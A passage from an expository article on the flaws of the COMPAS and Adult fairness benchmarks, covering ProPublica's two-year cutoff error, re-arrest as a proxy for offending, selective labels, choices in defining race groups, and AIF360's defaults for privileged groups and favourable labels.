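| Up to 1 April 2014 | 3,963 | 2,253 | 36.2% |
| After 1 April 2014 | 0 | 998 | 100% |
| Whole file | 3,963 | 3,251 | 45.1% |

The 998 extra people increase the number with a new arrest by 44%. Barenstein corrects the data by dropping everyone screened after 1 April 2014, which leaves 6,216 people.

This cutoff is arguably still slightly too late. ProPublica's rule drops someone who was screened in March 2014, then spent three months in jail and had no new arrest, because they can't have had two years at liberty by April 2016. Barenstein also tried a cutoff of 15 January 2014, and the base rate was almost the same, at 36.3%.

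He also checked the result with survival analysis, which follows each person for as long as the data allow and estimates how many would have had a new arrest by a given time. This method can include people with a short follow-up without giving extra weight to those with a new arrest. For the 10,331 people before the two-year rule is applied, the estimated share with a new arrest within two years is 34%, compared with 37% for the corrected file and 46% for ProPublica's. *Fairness Is More Than Algorithms* (2025) similarly uses the benchmark to study the time until a new arrest in about 10,000 defendants, instead of a yes-or-no label after two years.

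The error also remains in the smaller version with 6,172 people, because ProPublica's further filter is based on the charge and the score and doesn't remove people for a late screening. The base rate in this version is 45.5%.

#### Which metrics change

The correction changes some metrics a lot and others not at all because of whom it removes from the data. ProPublica's test of the COMPAS score, which treats a medium or high score as a prediction of re-arrest, illustrates this.

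| | Two-year file | Removed | Corrected file |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new arrest, low score (true negative) | 2,681 | 0 | 2,681 |
| No new arrest, medium or high score (false positive) | 1,282 | 0 | 1,282 |
| New arrest, low score (false negative) | 1,216 | 375 | 841 |
| New arrest, medium or high score (true positive) | 2,035 | 623 | 1,412 |
| All | 7,214 | 998 | 6,216 |

The false positive rate is calculated only from people without a new arrest. The 998 people the correction removes all had a new arrest, so their scores do not affect the rate, which is 1,282 out of 3,963, or 0.323, in both files.

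The positive predictive value is the share of people with a medium or high score who had a new arrest. In ProPublica's file, it is 0.61 (2,035 of 3,317 people). The correction removes 623 true positives but none of the 1,282 false positives, which lowers the value to 0.52 (1,412 of 2,694).

The correction raises the share of low-scoring people with no new arrest from 0.69 to 0.76, because it removes 375 of the tool's apparent misses (low-scoring people who had a new arrest).

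Removing the 998 people in the late group hardly changes the false negative rate (0.374 before and 0.373 after), because about 62% of them had a medium or high score, close to the 63% among the other people with a new arrest. If most of the late group had had low scores, removing them would have lowered the rate considerably.

Accuracy is also stable, at 0.654 and 0.658. The tool correctly classifies 63% of the people with a new arrest and 68% of those without one. Because these shares are close, changing the mix of the two groups has little effect on accuracy.

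#### How much the error matters

Barenstein writes that the practical importance of the mistake "may be limited", mainly because Northpointe developed its score on other data and is unlikely to have made the same error, so the mistake would not affect the scores courts use. ProPublica's central finding also holds in the corrected file, where black defendants still have a much higher false positive rate than white defendants. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) repeats ProPublica's false positive and false negative rates for the 7,214 people, and its use of figures from the uncorrected file therefore does little harm.

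The view is harder to accept for work that depends on the level of risk. Northpointe defended its product using the share of people with a given score who were later arrested again, and the error distorts those figures. The company used ProPublica's file for its reply and did not notice the problem, nor did a group of criminal justice researchers who published their own rebuttal.

The error affects benchmark experiments through the label. An ordinary model trained on the two-year file will predict an average re-arrest risk of about 45%, when the corrected rate is 36%. If the researcher also leaves the screening date in the features, the model can learn that everyone screened after 1 April 2014 has label 1. That rule is correct for all 998 people screened after that date, or 14% of the file, but it has nothing to do with how likely anyone is to commit a crime.

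## What the two labels measure

Papers that test a fairness method on COMPAS often assume, without saying so, that if the method equalises error rates between black and white defendants in the data, a court that used it would make fairer decisions about whom to release before trial. This follows only if re-arrest is a good measure of offending, the people in the dataset resemble the people a court would score, and fairer scores lead to fairer decisions.

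Many papers treat the label as the truth. *Learning Fairness-aware Relational Structures* (2020) uses recorded recidivism "as ground truth" for judging its models. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (November 2026) does the same in an experiment where participants grant or deny parole. A denial counts as correct if the person was later arrested again. The experiment also changes the setting from pretrial scoring to parole, which is early release from prison after a conviction. Broward County scored the people in ProPublica's file before trial, and some of them may never have been convicted.

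### Re-arrest as a stand-in for offending

The COMPAS label can be wrong because someone can commit a crime without being arrested, or police can arrest someone who committed no crime. Both are problems of construct validity, which is how well a recorded variable measures what it stands for.

Label errors affect fairness when they are more common in one group than another. Drug offences are the clearest case. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) cites surveys in which white Americans are at least as likely as black Americans to use or sell drugs, although black Americans are more than twice as likely to be arrested for doing so. If police search people on one street and not on another, the same behaviour produces label 1 on the first street and label 0 on the second. It also produces a longer criminal record on the first, and the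 number of earlier offences is one of the main features in any model trained on COMPAS.

Suppose that in each of two groups of 100 people, 40 commit a new crime within two years. Police catch all 40 in group A, which they watch closely, but only 20 in group B. A model flags some people in each group as high risk.

| People flagged | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Offended, arrested | 30 of 40 | 15 of 20 |
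| Offended, not arrested | none in this group | 5 of 20 |
| Did not offend | 12 of 60 | 11 of 60 |

A researcher sees only the arrests, so the 20 uncaught offenders in group B look like people who stayed out of trouble.

| | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate, recorded labels | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| False positive rate, recorded labels | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| True positive rate, true labels | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
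| False positive rate, true labels | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.02 |

The equalized odds difference is zero on the recorded labels, a perfect score, but the model actually flags three quarters of the offenders in group A and only half of those in group B. Testing on held-out data can't reveal this gap because the held-out labels contain the same error.

The true positive rates differ because the uncaught offenders have lower scores than the caught ones, perhaps because they have shorter records. If the model had flagged 15 of the 20 uncaught offenders, the actual true positive rate in group B would be 30 of 40, which is still 0.75. Fogliato and colleagues prove that the measured true positive rate is correct whenever every offender in a group has the same chance of escaping arrest, whatever their other characteristics. But the measured false positive rate is then wrong. Suppose the model flags those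 15 and also 12 of the 60 non-offenders in group B, the same as in group A. The recorded false positive rate in group B is 27 of 80, or 0.34, compared with 0.20 in group A, so the model would look unfair even though it treats the two groups identically.

### How much label error it takes

Nobody knows how many offenders the police in Broward County missed. Fogliato and colleagues therefore use sensitivity analysis to ask how many missed offenders it would take to change a conclusion about the COMPAS score. Their parameter α is the share of white defendants who offended without an arrest. For simplicity, they assume that there were no false arrests and that police caught every black defendant who offended. They suggest reading α as the extra share of missed offenders among white defendants compared with black defendants.

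In ProPublica's results, white defendants had a false positive rate of 23%, well below that of black defendants, and a false negative rate of 48%, well above it. The missed offenders are all among the white defendants recorded as having no new arrest. Correcting their labels changes the two white rates in ways that depend on how COMPAS had scored them:

- If more than 23% of them had a medium or high score, the white false positive rate falls, and the gap between black and white defendants widens.
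- If fewer than 52% of them had a medium or high score, the white false negative rate rises, and that gap widens.

Any percentage meets at least one of these conditions, and percentages between 23% and 52% meet both. So under these assumptions, at least one of ProPublica's two gaps is larger in reality than in the data.

At α = 0.12, white defendants would offend as often as black defendants, but the gaps in error rates would grow for most ways of distributing the missed offenders over the scores. They should disappear if, as defenders of the score often argue, they are only a by-product of a higher re-arrest rate among black defendants.

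The main argument in favour of COMPAS is also fragile. Its defenders showed that it was calibrated, meaning that black and white defendants with the same score had about the same re-arrest rate. But if twenty white defendants with a score of 8, less than 1% of the white defendants in the file, had reoffended without being re-arrested, a standard statistical test would reject calibration for reoffending. When Fogliato and colleagues required that no more than about a tenth of the offenders at any score had escaped re-arrest, the number needed rose only to 30.

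Label error can also make a tool look biased when it isn't. The same paper examines a risk score, built on Pennsylvania sentencing data, that seemed to overestimate white offenders' risk of reoffending. The apparent bias could disappear if 6.9% of white reoffenders had escaped arrest.

These are mostly worst cases. Fogliato and colleagues expect that real missed offenders are scattered across the scores, which would make the effects smaller. Without such an assumption, the possible range is very wide. For example, the area under the curve (AUC) is about 0.69 for white defendants, but at α = 0.12 the true value could be anywhere from 0.51, which is close to guessing, to 0.84. The AUC is the chance that a random person with label 1 has a higher score than a random person with label 0.

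### Which way the error runs

Some researchers have proposed using only arrests for violent crime, because police have less discretion over whether to make them. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) tested this idea on almost 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 states reported to the FBI between 2007 and 2016. Each incident had one victim and one offender, both recorded as black or white. The data include incidents that led to no arrest, and the table gives the share that led to one.

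| Offence | White offenders | Black offenders |
|---|---|---|
| Murder | 73% | 67% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |

For assault and robbery, police arrested white offenders considerably more often, the reverse of the pattern for drugs. Geography explains much of the difference. In Memphis, 26% of simple assaults led to an arrest, and 89% of the offenders were black. In and around Nashville, 54% led to an arrest, and 57% of the offenders were black. Within each area, police arrested black and white offenders at similar rates. But Memphis accounts for half of the Tennessee incidents with a black offender and only 5% of those with a white one, so the two groups' arrest rates differ by 20 percentage points statewide.

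Fogliato and colleagues offer two explanations for the low arrest rates in places with many black offenders. Police may put less effort into cases with black victims, or residents who distrust the police may cooperate less. The data can't distinguish between these explanations. They also can't provide a correction factor, because in a statistical model that accounted for weapons, injuries and other circumstances, the association between arrest and the offender's race was positive for some sets of incidents and negative for others.

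It is therefore unclear which way the COMPAS label is biased, because the 16 states did not include Florida and the label covers nearly every kind of offence. The drug figures suggest that too many black defendants have label 1 compared with white defendants who behaved the same way, while the assault and robbery figures suggest too few. The sensitivity analysis above, which assumes that all the missed offenders are white, fits the drug figures better. Fogliato and colleagues warn that a researcher who closes a gap in re-arrest predictions without knowing the direction of the bias may widen the gap in predictions of offending. Fixing the cutoff error that *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited* found would not help, since the corrected file still records arrests rather than offences.

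### Testing whether the score predicts youth or race instead

Even if nobody can observe offending, a researcher can check whether a score predicts something it shouldn't. In *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, Coston (2026) proposes a test of discriminant validity, which an algorithm has if it predicts the intended outcome better than an outcome nobody wants it to predict. Coston mainly asks whether the COMPAS score does more than pick out young defendants, because simple models that use only age and earlier offences predict re-arrest about as well as complex ones. Coston also tests whether the score does more than pick out defendants by race.

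The test for age has four steps:

1. Set aside part of the data and use it to convert the COMPAS score into a probability, separately for each outcome. A score of 8 might become a 60% chance of re-arrest and a 30% chance of being under 25.
2. For each remaining person, calculate the loss (the penalty for a poor prediction) for both outcomes.
3. Subtract the loss for re-arrest from the loss for age. A positive difference means that the score predicted re-arrest better for this person.
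4. Use a statistical test to see whether the differences are positive on the whole. (Coston uses the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks them by size and compares the positive ones with the negative ones.)

For a 40-year-old with a score of 8 who had a new arrest, the logarithmic loss is −ln(0.6) = 0.51 for re-arrest and −ln(0.7) = 0.36 for age. The difference, age minus re-arrest, is −0.15, so the score predicted this person's age better than their re-arrest.

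Coston found no evidence that the score predicts re-arrest better than youth (p ≈ 1.00). For race, the p-value of 0.0255 just missed the threshold of 0.025, which was stricter than the usual 0.05 because there were two tests. COMPAS failed both. Coston stresses that a failure is inconclusive, because the procedure strictly limits the chance of passing a bad score but not the chance of failing a good one.

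The result for age is weaker evidence than it seems. Only about a fifth of the people in the file are under 25, so guessing that someone is 25 or older is usually right. A useless score that gave everyone a 20% chance of being under 25 and a 45% chance of re-arrest would have an average loss of 0.50 for age and 0.69 for re-arrest, so it would also fail by predicting age better than re-arrest. Coston converts the score separately for each outcome to protect against differences in base rates, but this difference in loss remains. It probably also affected Coston's other example, a model of law school performance. That model predicted race better than any measure of success for 91% of the people tested, in a dataset where 93% are white.

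The comparison with race is sounder, because about half of the people in the COMPAS file are black and 45% have label 1. The AUC avoids the problem because it doesn't depend on base rates. Coston reports an AUC of 0.70 for re-arrest, 0.69 for being under 25 and 0.68 for being black. The score therefore separates young defendants from older ones about as well as it separates people who will have a new arrest from those who won't. Some overlap is expected, because young people have more arrests. Coston also points out that a clear pass would not have shown that the label is sound, because a score can predict re-arrest very well even when re-arrest is a poor measure of crime.

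### Whom the labels cover, and for how long

A court that detains someone until trial never learns what that person would have done if released. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) calls this the problem of selective labels, in which earlier decisions determine which outcomes anyone can observe.

Suppose a judge releases 60 of 100 defendants and detains 40, and 15 of those released are arrested again, a re-arrest rate of 25%. If the judge had released everyone, the number of people re-arrested could have been anywhere from 15 to 55. A risk score is meant to be used for all 100 defendants, but its designers can check its predictions only for the 60 who were released.

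The same gap affects error rates. The judge released 15 people who went on to have a new arrest. Of all the people who would have had a new arrest if free, the share the judge released could be anywhere from 27%, if all 40 detained people would have had one, to 100%, if none would have. *Evaluating Counterfactual Policies Using Instruments* (2025) addresses this problem in a study of racial disparities in New York City bail decisions. Part of the calculation comes directly from the records, but the rest depends on how much misconduct there would be if judges released everyone, so the paper derives a range of possible values instead of a single figure.

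Another approach is to estimate the missing outcomes. According to *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026), every method for doing so depends on unverifiable assumptions, and the choice of method changes how the resulting model behaves.

Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, prove that, under certain conditions, a model adjusted for fairness on the observed cases stays unfair to the same groups that the earlier decisions disadvantaged. If judges hold one group to a stricter standard, the members they release are unusually low-risk, so equal error rates among released people are weak evidence of equal error rates among everyone else. Kallus and Zhou illustrate the result with police stops in New York.

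In COMPAS the selection is only partial. Someone who spent a few weeks in jail and then two years outside is still in the file. But their label describes what they did after a detention that may have made them lose a job or a home, while a court needs to know what they would have done if released at once. People held for longer are mostly missing unless they were arrested again.

*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) uses COMPAS to build a simulation in which an algorithm chooses between jail and bail. The simulated defendants have only an age and a number of earlier offences, and the only possible change is that reoffending on bail adds one offence. The paper's new method was the only one to bring the racial difference in accuracy below 0.05. The paper states that the simulation does not fully represent the real system. The simulation also draws on incomplete records, a problem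 that making it more realistic would not fix.

The COMPAS label also covers the wrong period. A pretrial decision concerns the time until the case ends, but the label covers two years, and Bao and colleagues point out that it includes arrests after the case has closed. If a defendant is charged in January 2013, the case ends that June, and police arrest the defendant again in November 2014, the label is 1, even though nothing went wrong before trial and the judge was right to release the defendant.

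Bao and colleagues add that American courts accept very few reasons for detaining someone before trial, chiefly the risk that the person will flee or commit a violent crime. The usual COMPAS label counts non-violent offences and leaves out missed court dates. Even a perfect record of offending over two years would therefore be a poor measure of the risks a judge has to assess.

### From a score to a judge's decision

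A risk score is usually only advisory, so equal recommendations for two groups can lead to unequal release rates. Suppose the score recommends release for 70 of 100 black defendants and 70 of 100 white defendants. If the judge overrules 14 of the release recommendations for black defendants and 7 of those for white defendants, and follows the rest, 56 black defendants and 63 white defendants are released.

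Bao and colleagues collected evidence on how judges use risk scores. Many judges ignore the recommendations, even where the explicit aim is to jail fewer people. Some studies suggest that judges depart from them more often for black defendants than for white ones, and more often when the recommendation is to detain. It isn't yet clear whether this widens or narrows racial differences in detention. Judges have also resisted proposals to make them explain in writing why they overrule a score.

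Local officials also have discretion, because they decide what a given score leads to. Bao and colleagues cite a comparison in which the predicted chance of re-arrest for "high-risk" people ranged from 10% to 42% across tools. The guidelines for one widely used tool, the Public Safety Assessment, suggest never using it as a reason to recommend detention. When Cook County, Illinois, adopted it in 2015, officials recommended detention for everyone with the highest score.

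*The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* cites research by the legal scholar Megan Stevenson on a Kentucky law that made pretrial risk assessment mandatory. Missed court dates and pretrial crime rose afterward.

Some machine-learning papers treat "granted bail" as the favourable outcome, but bail usually requires money, and many defendants who can't pay stay in jail.

Most of this evidence comes from other places and other tools, so it doesn't show how Broward's judges used COMPAS. The dataset doesn't show this either, because it has no clear record of pretrial decisions. The evidence also doesn't prove that a fairer score is useless. Judges without a score may be less consistent, and Bao and colleagues quote Stevenson's view that the important comparison is with the status quo or other realistic alternatives. Researchers can't make that comparison with a benchmark experiment,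 because it involves no judges.

### Adult's label records no decision

The COMPAS task relates to a real decision, which is whether a judge releases a defendant. Nobody makes a similar decision about whether a person's income exceeds $50,000, the label in Adult. That depends on many things, including schooling, hiring, pay, hours and (because the label usually reflects a couple's joint income) marriage. Fabris and colleagues call the Adult prediction task "contrived" and doubt that it has much social use. They rate the COMPAS task as realistic, despite the faults in its label.

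This makes it hard to say what a fairer prediction on Adult would correct. Suppose a method achieves demographic parity by predicting a high income for 24 of every 100 men and 24 of every 100 women, when about 30 of the men and 11 of the women have the high-income label. At least 13 of those 24 women must have lower incomes than the model predicts, and the model must miss at least 6 of the 30 high-income men. The predictions don't raise any woman's income, and if their purpose were to describe who has a high income, they would wrongly show that men and women are equally likely to have one.

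If someone acted on the prediction, its effect would depend on the use. A lender might offer loans to people whom the model predicts to have high incomes. The 13 women would then get loans they would otherwise have missed, which could help them or leave them with debts they can't repay. A charity might use the same model to decide who doesn't need support, and would then deny support to the same 13 women. Papers on Adult nearly always treat ">50K" as the favourable outcome, but nothing in the dataset justifies preferring the lender's point of view to the charity's.

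Equal opportunity is a little easier to interpret, because it requires only that the model recognise high incomes equally well among men and women. That is reasonable to expect of an accurate model, but whether anybody is worse off when the model misses a high income again depends on how the model is used.

### What researchers can still test on imperfect labels

A researcher can accept all of these objections and still use the data to test mitigation methods. Most of these methods are designed to reduce a gap measured against whatever labels they are given. The researcher can test whether a method does this on a particular dataset and how much accuracy it loses. The result would be just as valid if the labels recorded something other than re-arrest.

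*Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) takes this position in a direct response to Bao and colleagues, who had advised against using COMPAS as a generic benchmark. The paper improves on an earlier method that used the dataset, and it reports COMPAS results "only as a technical comparison" with that work, cautioning that reliable ground truth does not exist. This position is consistent, but it means making no claim about courts. The main remaining reason to use COMPAS rather than another table with two groups and a label is comparison with earlier papers.

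A bolder reply is that fairness methods may help even when the labels are wrong. Fogliato and colleagues compared two fairness methods with an ordinary model and the COMPAS score, setting each to flag about 30% of defendants. For the ordinary model and the COMPAS score, no arrangement of missed offenders with α up to 0.2 would make the true error rates equal between black and white defendants. For the two fairness methods, equality became possible once α exceeded 0.08. This is encouraging, but the analysis shows only that the fairness methods' true error rates could be equal, and it again assumes that all the missed offenders are white.

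*The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* goes further, arguing that anyone who thinks COMPAS is a biased measure of recidivism should not expect a fairness constraint to make a model worse at predicting recidivism. In the example of groups A and B, a fairness method could lead the model to flag ten more of the uncaught offenders in group B. The model would then make ten fewer correct predictions according to the recorded labels, but ten more in reality. If it flagged ten more people in group B who did nothing, it would make ten fewer correct predictions both according to the labels and in reality. The recorded labels are the same in both cases, so a researcher with only the COMPAS file can't tell which has happened.

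## How protected and privileged groups are defined

The column that records each person's group contains errors, as does the label. Researchers also simplify the group column, usually to two groups, and how they do this can double the reported gap.

### What each dataset records

| | Adult | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | Male, Female | Male, Female |
| Race | White, Black, Asian-Pac-Islander, Amer-Indian-Eskimo, Other | African-American, Caucasian, Hispanic, Asian, Native American, Other |
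| Age | In years, from 17 to 90 | In years, and in three bands |
| Origin of sex and race | Answers to a survey | Records of the Broward County Sheriff's Office |

Adult records each person's sex and race as reported to a Census Bureau interviewer. The answers often came from a relative, because one adult usually answers for the whole household. At the time, the survey allowed only one race per person.

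"Asian-Pac-Islander" is the most clearly outdated of the five race values that the UCI Machine Learning Repository lists for Adult. It follows a 1977 federal standard that put people of Chinese, Indian, Samoan and Native Hawaiian descent in one class. In 1997 the Office of Management and Budget, which sets these categories for federal agencies, split the class into "Asian" and "Native Hawaiian or Other Pacific Islander" and let people choose more than one race. The survey behind Adult adopted both changes in 2003. Asian people greatly outnumber Pacific Islanders in the United States, so an average for the combined class is almost useless for describing Pacific Islanders. Researchers cannot reliably divide Adult's 1,519 people in this class between the two newer categories, because country of birth helps with someone born in the Philippines but not with someone born in Hawaii, who is listed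 under "United-States".

Bao and colleagues criticise COMPAS for having no Pacific Islander category and for treating Hispanic as a race. Under the federal standard of the time, Hispanic origin was an ethnicity, which people of any race could have. A black Cuban defendant could appear in the data as either African-American or Hispanic, depending on the official who filled in the form. The documentation page *compas*, for a version of the data in the programming language R, labels the race column "Ethnicity", although its values include "Caucasian" and "African American".

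Federal practice moved closer to the county's in 2024, when the Office of Management and Budget adopted a single question about race and ethnicity that lists Hispanic as an option alongside white and black. The main consequence of the old difference for the benchmarks is that "white" includes most Hispanic people in Adult, while in COMPAS it excludes anyone an official recorded as Hispanic.

The COMPAS file doesn't show whether officials asked defendants about their race or judged by appearance. Bao and colleagues cite a study of criminal justice data in which officers' racial designations were inconsistent for everyone except the people they designated as black. If Broward's records follow the same pattern, the African-American group is fairly reliable, but the boundaries between "Caucasian", "Hispanic" and "Other" are not. How often officials misrecord race is largely unknown, and Bao and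 colleagues suggest that criminal justice may need its own studies of this. Under certain conditions, some fairness methods still reduce a gap when the group column contains errors, but that doesn't help anyone measure how large the gap is.

### From six races to two groups

Simson, Fabris and Kern (2024), in *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research*, examined 142 publications to see how researchers handle protected attributes. COMPAS appeared in 69 of them, and 59 of these gave enough information to reconstruct how the researchers had handled the race column.

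| Treatment of race | Papers |
|---|---|
| Dropped the people in some groups | 38 |
| Kept everyone but merged some groups | 20 |
| Kept all six groups | 1 |

Of these 59 papers, 53 ended with two groups. The most common choice was to keep black and white defendants and drop everyone else. Only the paper that kept all six groups treated Asian or Native American defendants as separate groups. Few papers described their choice, and fewer gave a reason for it.

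The publications date from 2021 or earlier, but Simson and colleagues also checked a set of papers from 2023 and found largely the same practices. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (Elzayn and Goldin, 2026) also compares black with white defendants in COMPAS and women with men in Adult, and lists the restriction to a single binary attribute among its limitations.

In *Ethical Adversaries*, Delobelle, Temple and colleagues (2020) kept only the 5,278 black and white defendants because the other groups were much smaller, "e.g., only 31 instances for people of Asian descent". They acknowledge that many studies exclude minorities in this way. But the example is not representative of the people removed. Of the 894 people this choice drops from the usual 6,172, 509 are Hispanic. The 894 are almost as many people as there are in German Credit, another dataset used in the paper, which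 has 1,000.

Merging small racial groups keeps everyone in the data. In *Learning Optimal Fair Decision Trees*, Jo, Aghaei and colleagues (2023) moved the 42 Asian and Native American defendants in COMPAS into "Other" to get better estimates of fairness metrics, leaving four groups. A more drastic merger puts everyone who isn't white into one group.

Sometimes a reader can't tell which of these happened. In *A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework*, Rahman, Pan and Foulds (2025) say they compare only "Caucasian" with "African-American", but then say they merged labels such as "Asian" and "Other" because the samples were small. They don't say what they merged them into. They give the dataset's size as 7,214, which is the whole two-year file, but only 6,150 of those people are black or white.

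Researchers who divide people into two groups by age disagree about where to put the cut-off. Simson and colleagues found three ways of dividing age in nine papers that used another dataset, about a Portuguese bank's telephone marketing. Some papers compared younger with older customers, and others compared customers between 25 and 60 with everyone else.

### The same scores, five gaps

The effect of these choices is easy to calculate for the COMPAS score itself, because Responsibly prints the number of people of each race at each score in the 6,172-person file. Counting 5 or more as high risk gives these shares:

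| Race | People | High risk | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| African-American | 3,175 | 1,829 | 57.6% |
| Caucasian | 2,103 | 696 | 33.1% |
| Hispanic | 509 | 141 | 27.7% |
| Other | 343 | 70 | 20.4% |
| Asian | 31 | 7 | 22.6% |
| Native American | 11 | 8 | 72.7% |

The demographic parity difference, the gap in the share predicted 1, then depends on who is in each group:

| Comparison | Shares | Gap in percentage points |
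|---|---|---|
| Everyone else and white | 50.5% and 33.1% | 17.4 |
| Black and white only | 57.6% and 33.1% | 24.5 |
| Black and everyone else | 57.6% and 30.8% | 26.8 |
| Largest gap between any two of the four groups that Jo and colleagues used | 57.6% and 22.1% | 35.5 |
| Largest gap between any two of the six groups | 72.7% and 20.4% | 52.3 |

Each defendant's score is the same in every row. The first gap is the smallest because most of the people merged with black defendants have lower scores than white defendants, which lowers the merged group's average. In the third row, the same people are merged with white defendants and lower that group's average instead. The last gap is based on eleven Native American defendants, so it is too uncertain to use.

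A two-group comparison can also hide the effects of a mitigation method. Suppose a post-processing method closes the gap between white defendants and everyone else by withdrawing 34.5% of the high-risk ratings in every non-white group. The share of defendants rated high-risk in the merged non-white group is then 33.1%, the same as among white defendants, so the two-group comparison shows no gap. But 37.8% of black defendants still have a high-risk rating. Among the remaining non-white defendants, the share falls from 25.3% to 16.6%, although it was already below the white share.

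Treating Hispanic as a separate race in COMPAS has little effect on the gap between black and white defendants. If officials had recorded all 509 Hispanic defendants as white, the gap would be 25.6 points instead of 24.5.

Merging all non-white groups into one also shrinks the racial gap in Adult. In the training file, 25.6% of white people and 12.4% of black people have the high-income label, a gap of 13.2 points. The gap between white people and everyone else is 10.3 points, mainly because the merged group includes Asian and Pacific Islander people, 26.6% of whom have the label. A method could therefore narrow the gap between "White" and "Non-white" by predicting high incomes for more Asian people, who already have the label slightly more often than white people, without changing its predictions for black people.

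### The defaults in AI Fairness 360

Many researchers don't choose the groups themselves, because the software package AI Fairness 360 (AIF360) has already done so. It provides two loaders for each dataset, which are short programs that fetch the data and prepare them. They come with these defaults:

| Loader | Race | Privileged sex | Favourable outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdultDataset | White privileged, everyone else merged | Male | Income above $50,000 |
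| fetch_adult | White privileged, everyone else merged | Male | Income above $50,000 |
| CompasDataset | Caucasian privileged, everyone else merged | Female | No re-arrest |
| fetch_compas | All races kept | Female | No re-arrest |

In AIF360's *Base Class*, on which AdultDataset and CompasDataset rely, the user names the privileged values, and the software merges all other values into one unprivileged group. CompasDataset first applies ProPublica's filter, as its AIF360 source code shows, so it starts from 6,172 people instead of 7,214.

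AIF360's newer loaders, fetch_adult and fetch_compas, share an option called "binary_race", but it works differently in each. In fetch_adult it is on by default and merges all non-white people into one group. In fetch_compas it is off by default, and switching it on drops everyone who is neither black nor white.

Naming the toolkit isn't enough to identify the groups being compared. Elzayn and Goldin state that they use the AIF360 versions of the data and compare black with white defendants. An option in AIF360's fetch_compas function produces that comparison, but the default in its CompasDataset class compares white defendants with everyone else.

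The toolkit treats women as the privileged sex in COMPAS and men as the privileged sex in Adult. "Privileged" here means only that the group has the favourable outcome more often. In the 6,172-person COMPAS file, police re-arrested about 35% of the women and 48% of the men. In Adult, men have the high-income label more often. The documentation for fetch_compas includes a warning that its coding of women as 1 and men as 0 is "opposite the convention of other datasets".

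It is easy to choose the wrong privileged group for sex in COMPAS, and AIF360's own documentation is inconsistent. The default for CompasDataset treats women as privileged, but the example on the same page sets men as the privileged group. The example was probably copied from the page for Adult, which has nearly the same lines. AIF360 calculates the demographic parity difference as the unprivileged group's rate of favourable outcomes minus the privileged group's. With the default, the recorded labels give 0.52 for men minus 0.65 for women, or −0.13. A user who copies the example gets +0.13 from the same data, which looks like a bias in favour of women even though they are now labelled unprivileged.

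### When 1 is the unfavourable outcome

In most fairness formulas, 1 stands for the outcome people want. Delobelle and colleagues write that a prediction of 1 "is generally the desired outcome". This is true for hiring and lending, and by convention for Adult, but not for COMPAS, where a prediction of 1 means high risk and can keep someone in jail.

AIF360 records which label is favourable separately from the labels themselves. Its base class recodes the favourable label as 1 only if the labels aren't already the numbers 0 and 1. COMPAS labels already are, so AIF360 leaves them unchanged and records 0 as favourable. If a researcher exports the data to a program that treats 1 as favourable, the favourable and unfavourable outcomes will be swapped.

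Suppose a model rates 60 of 100 black defendants and 30 of 100 white defendants as high risk, and a researcher applies the "80% rule", a guideline from US employment law. The rule treats a selection process as suspect if the disadvantaged group's rate of favourable outcomes is below 80% of the privileged group's.

| Outcome treated as favourable | Black | White | Ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
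| High risk | 60% | 30% | 2.0 | Passes |
| Low risk | 40% | 70% | 0.57 | Fails |

If high risk is coded as the favourable outcome, the model appears to favour black defendants because it labels them high risk twice as often. The absolute demographic parity difference would be 0.3 under either coding, so the mistake does not affect a paper that reports only this number, but it does affect ratios and signed differences.

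Delobelle and colleagues report such a ratio, 2.192, for their COMPAS model before mitigation, which would pass a test that requires at least 0.8. Together with the reported difference of 0.466, it implies that the model flagged roughly 86% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants. For the favourable outcome of not being flagged, the ratio is about 0.23, which fails the test. The mistake doesn't affect their conclusion, because they correctly read the high ratio as bias against black defendants, but a reader who applied the formula as printed would conclude the opposite.

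The error can also stop a mitigation method from working. Jo and colleagues describe an older method for decision trees that subtracts the marginalised group's rate of positive predictions from the dominant group's and acts only if the difference is above a limit. In the example above, with high risk coded as positive, the difference is 0.3 minus 0.6, or −0.3. This is below any limit the researcher would set, so the method would not change the model.

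In the paper by Rahman and colleagues, it is hard to tell which direction the ratio runs. Their formulas divide the unprivileged group's average probability of the "favorable class" by the privileged group's, but they describe recidivism in COMPAS as 1, the positive label. Taken literally, this should normally produce ratios above 1, because models trained on these data predict recidivism for black defendants more often. The ratios they report before mitigation are between 0.55 and 0.73, so they presumably reversed either the label or the groups in the calculation. Their COMPAS results also need caution because the model's accuracy is about 97%, far above the 65% of the COMPAS score, and a model could reach 97% on the two-year file by copying the is_recid column, which nearly duplicates the label.

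Which outcome is favourable depends on what happens to people after the prediction. For pretrial release it is low risk, but high risk can be favourable when it leads to help. Rahman and colleagues also consider social workers who use the prediction to decide who gets job training, mental health care or housing after release. If the model fails to predict a re-arrest, someone goes without help, so it makes sense to ask whether it finds the people who need help equally well in each group.

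### Three meanings of "protected"

Fairness papers call an attribute or group "protected" when the law forbids discrimination on that ground, when the dataset has a column for it, or when a group does worse in the data. An attribute or group that meets one of these criteria often doesn't meet all three.

Anti-discrimination law mostly protects everyone from discrimination on a given ground, such as sex. An American employer may not reject someone for being a man or for being a woman, so in the legal sense there is usually no "unprotected" group. Age is an exception, because the main federal law on age discrimination at work covers only people aged 40 and over. Fairness papers tend to focus on discrimination against the young. Delobelle et al. and Jo et al. both divide German Credit at age 25, and Jo et al. call the younger group marginalised.

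Simson and colleagues compiled the grounds named in six international human rights documents, US lending law and EU employment law. The table compares some of these grounds with the columns in the two benchmarks.

| Legally protected ground | Adult | COMPAS, two-year file |
|---|---|---|
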